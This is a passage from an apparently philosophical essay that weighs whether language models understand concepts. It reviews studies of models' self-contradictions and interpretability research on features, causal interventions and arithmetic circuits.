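The formal framework also does not allow for slips. It gives each person a single interpretation, and anyone with the correct interpretation sorts everything correctly. Real people who understand a concept get tired, misread questions and miscount syllables. If we treat each of their mistakes as proof of a wrong interpretation, we would have to conclude that many of them have potemkin understanding too.

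Another objection is that asking for one definition is a very short test. The researchers added classification questions, and models that passed the longer test did only modestly better afterwards. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten further questions correctly. A model that gets each question right nine times out of ten will get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time, so this standard makes fairly good performance look poor.

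In the experiment where models marked their own work, either the answer or the mark must be wrong whenever the two conflict. The researchers say the experiment therefore gives a lower limit on how often models misunderstand, but a model may mark an answer wrongly for some other reason, such as losing track of the generations in a family tree. To catch models that approve of everything, the researchers also had them write slightly wrong answers and mark those. A model might understand the concept perfectly well but lack the skill to write an answer that is only slightly wrong.

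These objections affect how we should describe the failures, but the failures are still evidence about structure. If a model sorted and wrote examples using the definition it gives, its mistakes should follow from mistakes in that definition, as they do for the person who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables, but often they don't. The simplest explanation is that the model's definitions and its uses of a concept depend on partly different mechanisms, or on a shared one that works unreliably. We can't tell which from these results, and neither explanation implies a sentence-by-sentence store.

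### Older and newer models

The models in the study came out in 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced, so the error rates should not be taken as estimates for the models of late 2026. The study allows some comparison between ordinary models and early "reasoning" models, which were trained to work through a problem before answering. The results are mixed. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, contradicted itself about its own examples less than 2 per cent of the time, far less than GPT-4o. But when it marked its answers to new questions, about 33 per cent of the marks were wrong, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at classification but considerably worse at editing.

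Greater consistency did not reliably bring greater accuracy. A model that always gave consistent answers could still have the concept wrong, like a person who keeps making the same mistake, and a tester would need an independent standard to detect the error.

Mancoridis and colleagues have published their questions and data, so the experiment can be repeated on a current model. But the questions may now be in the training data of new models, and they no longer meet Shieber's condition that the tester keep them secret. A better repetition would use the same 32 concepts with new poems, games and posts, and would give the same tasks to people.

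## What has been found inside language models

When a language model defines a haiku correctly but can't complete one, its answers don't show whether it has two mechanisms or a single unreliable one. A teacher can only ask such a pupil more questions, but researchers who have a copy of the model can read every number in it, change any of them, and run the same sentence again to see the effect.

### How a model turns text into a prediction

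Most language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Suppose the text is "The dog is under the". The model continues it in these steps:

1. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. It looks up each token in a table and finds a long list of numbers. In Google's Gemma4-12B, each list has 3,840 numbers.
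3. The lists pass through a series of layers, 48 of them in Gemma4-12B. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between positions, so that the list for "under" can take in something about the dog. Another component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons.
4. The program uses the final list at the last position to give every token in the vocabulary a probability. "Table" should do well and "sings" badly.
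5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

All this consists mainly of multiplying the lists by the model's weights, or parameters. The weights are standing parts because they stay the same from one sentence to the next, while the lists are passing states. Some models use only a portion of their weights for each token, but they still use each portion for many sentences. This reuse doesn't by itself prove that a language model is like Wanda, who has one state for each word, rather than Lisa, who has an entry for each sentence.

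That doesn't follow, as two tiny networks for Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates show. Each has twenty inputs, one for each word, and an input is 1 if its word occurs in the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The first network has a hundred neurons, one for each sentence. The neuron for "Fa" adds the inputs for "F" and "a" and writes out "John is bald" only if the total is 2. The second has twenty neurons, one for each word. Its neuron for "a" writes out "John", its neuron for "F" writes out "is bald", and a further component joins the two.

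Both networks use all their weights for every sentence. In the first, the computer does 2,000 multiplications each time, one per weight, although 1,800 of them involve a zero. But if we delete one neuron, the first network, which corresponds to Lisa, loses one sentence, while the second, which corresponds to Wanda, loses ten.

Lisa and Wanda would also both lose ten sentences if the input for "a" broke, just as Block's conversation machine would go wrong on every remark about dogs if its D key stuck. So the fact that a language model's table has a row for each token proves little. According to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the older models GPT-2 and OPT even use the same table for input tokens and for choosing output tokens. To find out whether a model is more like Lisa or Wanda, we have to know what happens between input and output.

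### What counts as a part

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, partly because the model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity that go with one concept, which they call features, rather than individual neurons.

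Researchers usually assume that a model combines features by adding them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, where *h* is the model's internal state at some point and each *c* is the list of numbers for one concept. The state for "Fa" might then be the list for John plus the list for baldness. A researcher could subtract John, add Harry, and see whether the model continued as it would from "Fb".

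A sum has no order, so if the concepts in "Ann loves Bob" were only Ann, loving and Bob, the model's state would be the same for "Bob loves Ann". The model would need different lists for Ann as the one who loves and Ann as the one who is loved, or some other way of keeping track of who loves whom. Ludwig's example "Theaetetus flies" raised the same problem.

### Changing a part to see what it does

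A causal intervention is a change to part of a system, made to see which of its responses change. In the simplest kind, removal, researchers set the activity of some neurons or features to zero and test the model on many sentences. This is like asking which sentences a speaker loses together after an injury, except that the researchers choose the injury and can undo it.

Removing part of a model can show that the part is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) therefore tests both, in models trained to do arithmetic in artificial languages. The models could still do the arithmetic when the researchers kept only five regular patterns of variation in one component's activity, and did badly without those patterns.

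The most informative intervention is a swap. Researchers run the model on two sentences, copy part of its state from one run into the other, and predict the new answer. This resembles Davies's revision test, in which "a" comes to refer to Harry and we check whether all ten sentences change accordingly. A swap also helps to exclude parts that merely keep the system working, just as swapping the batteries of two calculators would not make either one give the other's answers.

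A person may lose her speech and still understand what others say, but the question of whether she has kept one ability without the other has no good counterpart for language models. *Reading Without a Reader* describes three unsuccessful attempts to design a behavioural test that would separate comprehension from production in these models. Every such test measures the probabilities the model gives to the next token, so the measurements of comprehension and production are bound to be connected whatever is going on inside the model.

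### Units that respond to grammar

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether different sentences use the same parts of a model. They examined seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 points of English grammar. One sentence in each pair was grammatical and the other was not, on the pattern of "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks".

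For each point of grammar, the researchers split the sentence pairs into two halves. In each half, they picked out the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A unit is one position in the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Depending on the point of grammar, between 63 and 95 per cent of the units they picked using one half were also picked using the other, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

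They then removed the units they had found with one half and tested the models on the other half. The models preferred the grammatical sentence 7.6 percentage points less often on average, compared with 1.7 points when the researchers removed the same number of units at random. So units selected with one set of sentences also matter for sentences outside it, as we would expect of Wanda and not of Lisa. But the effect varied a great deal between models, and was 21 points in Gemma and less than one point in DeepSeek's model.

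Different rules also shared some units. English has several kinds of agreement, as in "these dogs", "the dogs bark" and "the girl hurt herself". The units for one kind overlapped with those for another by 15 to 23 per cent, but with those for other points of grammar by only 6 to 8 per cent. But when the researchers swapped nouns or verbs without breaking any rule, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. That isn't far below 15, so some of the shared units may respond to odd word choices as well as to grammar.

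No unit in any model was among the top 1 per cent for all 67 points. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against general-purpose grammar units. The models could still have something like the joining axiom in Evans's theory, because the method finds only units that respond differently to good and bad sentences. It would miss a mechanism that combined words in the same way in both.

### From Dallas to Austin

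Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, handles meaning rather than grammar. They built a second network that imitates the model using 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They used this copy to guess how the model reached an answer, then tested the guess by changing the original model.

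In one example, the model correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have stored a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The researchers found features for Texas that were active between the prompt and the answer. When they suppressed these and switched on features for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

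Wright's challenge to Evans seemed to call for this kind of evidence. The change altered the answer in the way one would predict if the features stood for a US state, rather than just damaging it. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. A speaker could similarly have both a stored answer and a way of working it out, a possibility that Evans's example of two speakers leaves out.

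They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Part of the process was specific to each language, but the middle was largely the same. Of the 27 features in the shared part, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", which they had found using only English, and the model gave synonyms in all three languages. They could also change "small" to "hot", or change the language of the answer, without changing the rest.

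The sharing is partial. Only 10 of the 27 features had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three languages, and English seemed to be the default for output. Later research also suggests partial sharing. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), describes a common space in the middle layers and late features that control the output language. *What, Where, and How* (2026) cites work in which models use the same circuits for grammar that languages share and separate components for grammar specific to one language.

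### Adding without carrying

Arithmetic is a good test case because we know what the right method would look like. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku follows two paths at once when it adds 36 and 59. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was also active when the model predicted the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements, specifically the minute. It was active again when the model worked out the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence of a shared mechanism,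 because a citation doesn't look like a sum.

But when they asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from learning to add. This is a clear example of the gap Mancoridis and colleagues found between explaining a concept and using it, although both the answer and the explanation would have satisfied a teacher.

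Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less tidy arrangement in four other models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). Most of their detailed results concern Llama3-8B and numbers up to 1,000. Each operation has at most about a million pairs of such numbers, and a model with eight billion parameters could easily store all the answers. The storage argument, which rules out a list for long sentences, therefore doesn't rule one out here.

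The researchers traced the answers to about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Each seemed to follow a rough rule. For the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron was active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other rules depended on whether a number was even, or on its last digit. No single rule gave the answer, but many of them slightly raised the score of 158, which ended up highest. The researchers call this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

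They matched 91 per cent of the important neurons with some rule, although an overlap of only 60 per cent counted as a match. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer.

So *P(s)*, the set of parts whose removal would spoil a response, can leave out parts that matter, as it did for a system with two copies of one part. For many of these problems, the set may contain none of the rules, even though the model needs most of them. A person's understanding of an ordinary sentence could be similar, in which case we would have to remove parts in groups to find out what she relies on.

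None of Levesque's four books for adding numbers describes this arrangement. It isn't a list, since each rule covers thousands of problems, but it isn't the school method either. One reason may be, as Nikankin and colleagues point out, that these models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, while the school method requires separate digits.

### Six months after August

More recent work suggests that a collection of rough rules can be part of something more orderly. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" With 12 months and gaps of up to 24 months, there were only 288 questions, so the model could easily have stored a list of answers. The researchers also asked similar questions about weekdays and hours.

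Researchers found that, to work out which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. All the tasks, including ordinary addition, used the same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer. When the researchers took the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they moved the state from a question about months into a sum, the model produced the expected number more than 60 per cent of the time, if we count as correct the 114 it oddly tended to give instead of 14.

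The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group works rather like a clock. The hand of one clock goes round once every ten numbers, so it points to the same place for 14 and 24. Another goes round every two numbers and distinguishes only odd from even. Several clocks together identify a single number, much as the last digit and a rough estimate did in Claude. A neuron that Nikankin and colleagues would describe as following a rule about even numbers might be part of one of these clocks. The two studies used closely related models, so their findings may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

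Feucht and colleagues also looked at questions the model got wrong. To find the month twenty months after October, the model should add 20 and 10 to get 30, then convert 30 to June. In 63 per cent of the tests on such failures, its internal state contained the right sum. The model had failed at the later step in those cases, though someone who saw only the answers might conclude that it couldn't add 20 and 10.

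Other models do not necessarily add in the same way. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma4-12B, which can read problems as text or in pictures. The clock-like patterns produced 84 per cent of the effect of a swap in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23 per cent in Gemma. Like fragility, the disposition to give correct sums seems to have more than one basis.

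Their main question was whether Gemma represents 52 in the same way when it works out 17 + 35 from text and 91 − 39 from a picture. They swapped parts of its state according to the formula

*h*′ = *h*₁ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*₂ − *R*ᵀ*h*₁).

Here *h*₁ is the model's state while it works on one problem, and *h*₂ is its state while it works on another. *R* picks out 22 directions in the 3,840-dimensional state. The formula replaces the first state's components along those directions with the second's and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model now gives the answer to the second problem, those directions carry the answer.

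The directions the researchers found for text worked only partly for pictures, and vice versa. For the same operation, directions taken from the other medium had on average 53 per cent of the effect of the medium's own. When the researchers also rotated and rescaled the numerical changes they were transferring, the figure rose to 91 per cent. It is as if the model had two maps of the same town, with the same layout but drawn at different scales and turned at an angle to each other, so that a direction taken from one is wrong on the other.

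Two such maps could be counted as one shared part or as two. Juan and colleagues are right that the different tasks share a geometry, but the researchers worked out the rotation themselves, and its success doesn't show that the model ever carries it out. If Gemma learned something new about numbers from text, it might not be able to use it with pictures. The case also shows why similarity is weak evidence of a shared part. *Assign and Add* (2026) infers that a model uses one circuit both for plain numbers and for variables standing for those numbers, partly because its internal states are so similar in the two cases, but two separate maps could be just as similar.

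Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, but before it writes the 5 in 52, its state already contains information about the 2. Juan and colleagues found directions in that state that had almost no effect on the first digit but did affect the second. By changing only these directions, they could turn the second digit into the one they wanted in 78 per cent of cases. This result bears on the common description of language models as merely predicting the next word.

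### Two networks that draw the same skull

Arithmetic in Llama looks fairly unified, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that good output can hide much worse internal organisation. The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, and running it on every point produces the whole image. We can therefore check everything the network does, which is impossible with a language model.

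One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Its ancestors drew symmetrical shapes before they drew anything like a skull. The researchers gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it in the usual way to copy the picture. The second network learned to draw a skull that looks exactly the same.

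They then changed one weight at a time. In the first network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and most changes left the skull symmetrical. In the second, changing a weight just distorted the picture. The first network mostly uses the same parts for both sides of the skull, while the second seems to have learned each side separately. The two networks are a real case of what Evans imagined with his two speakers.

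Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation "fractured" and "entangled", and suggest that large language models may have it too. It is fractured because the network represents one idea several times in unconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with things they should not affect. A fractured model might count bricks one way and apples another, though it need not have an entry for each sentence.

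Their evidence about language models is much weaker, because it comes from the models' output. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. When the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. The researchers say this clearly shows that the model used different procedures for the two sums. But Llama often computed the right sum for a question about months and then gave the wrong month. GPT-3 might likewise have used one procedure for both sums and made a mistake in reading the question or writing the answer. We would have to look inside the model to find out.

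GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues recognise that it might have developed a single procedure, or might just have more separate ones that cover more cases. They also accept that training on far more examples could lead a network to unify what it has learned. Their skull network had only one picture to copy, so a general rule would have helped it less.

### Degrees of understanding

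If we can find out what mechanisms a model uses, perhaps we can use them to judge how well it understands. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a proposal of this kind. They start from an idea common among philosophers, that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding** requires a feature that brings together different appearances of one thing. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to its name, to descriptions of it in several languages and to pictures.
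- **State-of-the-world understanding** requires links between features that correspond to facts, such as a link between Michael Jordan and being a basketball player.
- **Principled understanding** requires a compact mechanism that connects many facts, such as a general way of adding in place of a list of sums.

They think a feature must be active at the right times, respond most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge rather than to bridges in general, and help cause what the model does. Anthropic researchers tested the feature's effect on the model by raising its activity to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

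The best evidence for the third level is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its examples and does badly on new ones, then much later suddenly begins to get new ones right. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall at about the same time, so it seems to have replaced the memorised examples with a rule.

Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, rather than whether language models understand in general. This fits the evidence well, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had both a shortcut and a two-step route from Dallas to Austin, and a model could have a compact mechanism for adding but only a memorised answer to a riddle. The three levels also help the view that understanding is an ability that comes about in a suitable way, because they partly specify what "suitable" means and we can at least look for them.

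### Can the evidence bear this weight?

Interventions may create effects instead of revealing them. If we raise a feature to ten times its normal maximum, it may do something it never does under ordinary conditions. Lindsey and colleagues had to set the features for "synonym" to six times their normal strength, and Feucht and colleagues used a factor of ten in one of their experiments. Exchanges between two ordinary states, like the one that turned 6 + 8 into February, are more convincing because they use activity the model produces by itself.

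Some of these studies also used a computer search to find the directions that made a swap succeed. With 3,840 dimensions to choose from, such a search might find directions that control the answer but that the model doesn't normally use. Juan and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their rotations on problems they had not used to fit them, and by checking that random rotations failed. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident, but they can't show that the model normally uses the directions the search found.

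Failed interventions are even harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes two unsuccessful attempts to isolate the part of a model's state that holds the carried digit in addition, and notes that the information may still be there. The paper also considers models that write out their working. One model got 89 per cent of 100 sums right when given its own complete working, but only 19 per cent when given the first two-thirds of it. The written working clearly influences the answer, but the complete working usually ended with the correct answer, so the model may have copied it.

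Another worry is that researchers have explained little of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the sentences they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the computation. They published their successes, so the examples are not typical. Their method also takes the model's attention as given, although in the French example an important step from "opposite" to "large" appeared to run through attention. Most of the detailed results concern arithmetic, or models that are small by the standards of late 2026.

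A single successful swap can show that a model has a mechanism that serves many sentences, but not that the model uses that mechanism whenever it should. This limit matters when the conclusion is that the model understands a concept, because people who say that usually mean to include all uses of the concept.

Even a complete account might not settle whether a model understands. Kumar and colleagues say their first network "does know" that the skull is symmetrical, because it represents the symmetry once and uses it for both sides. But the network can draw only one picture, and hardly anyone would say it understands faces. Heal's imaginary person with a spare heart has a compact mechanism that connects many facts about hearts, yet she needn't understand any of them. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the levels build on one another, so a mechanism for connecting facts counts only if the system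 also has concepts and knows some facts. That excludes the skull network, but the person with the spare heart is harder to exclude because she has many concepts of her own.

Searle would object that the features are just more symbols, which the man in his room could handle without learning that any of them had to do with a bridge. The systems reply is no stronger or weaker against this objection than against his original argument. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to pictures, but this would not persuade Searle, who gave the same answer about a robot with a camera.

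The evidence is more useful against the claim that a language model can't understand because it is only a giant list. That claim is about mechanisms, and researchers have shown that it is false for some tasks. The view that real understanding requires one tidy procedure for each concept has a different problem, because nobody has traced how Mara adds 36 and 59 in her head. She may well estimate the answer and check the last digit, and we wouldn't usually say that someone who does this doesn't understand addition.
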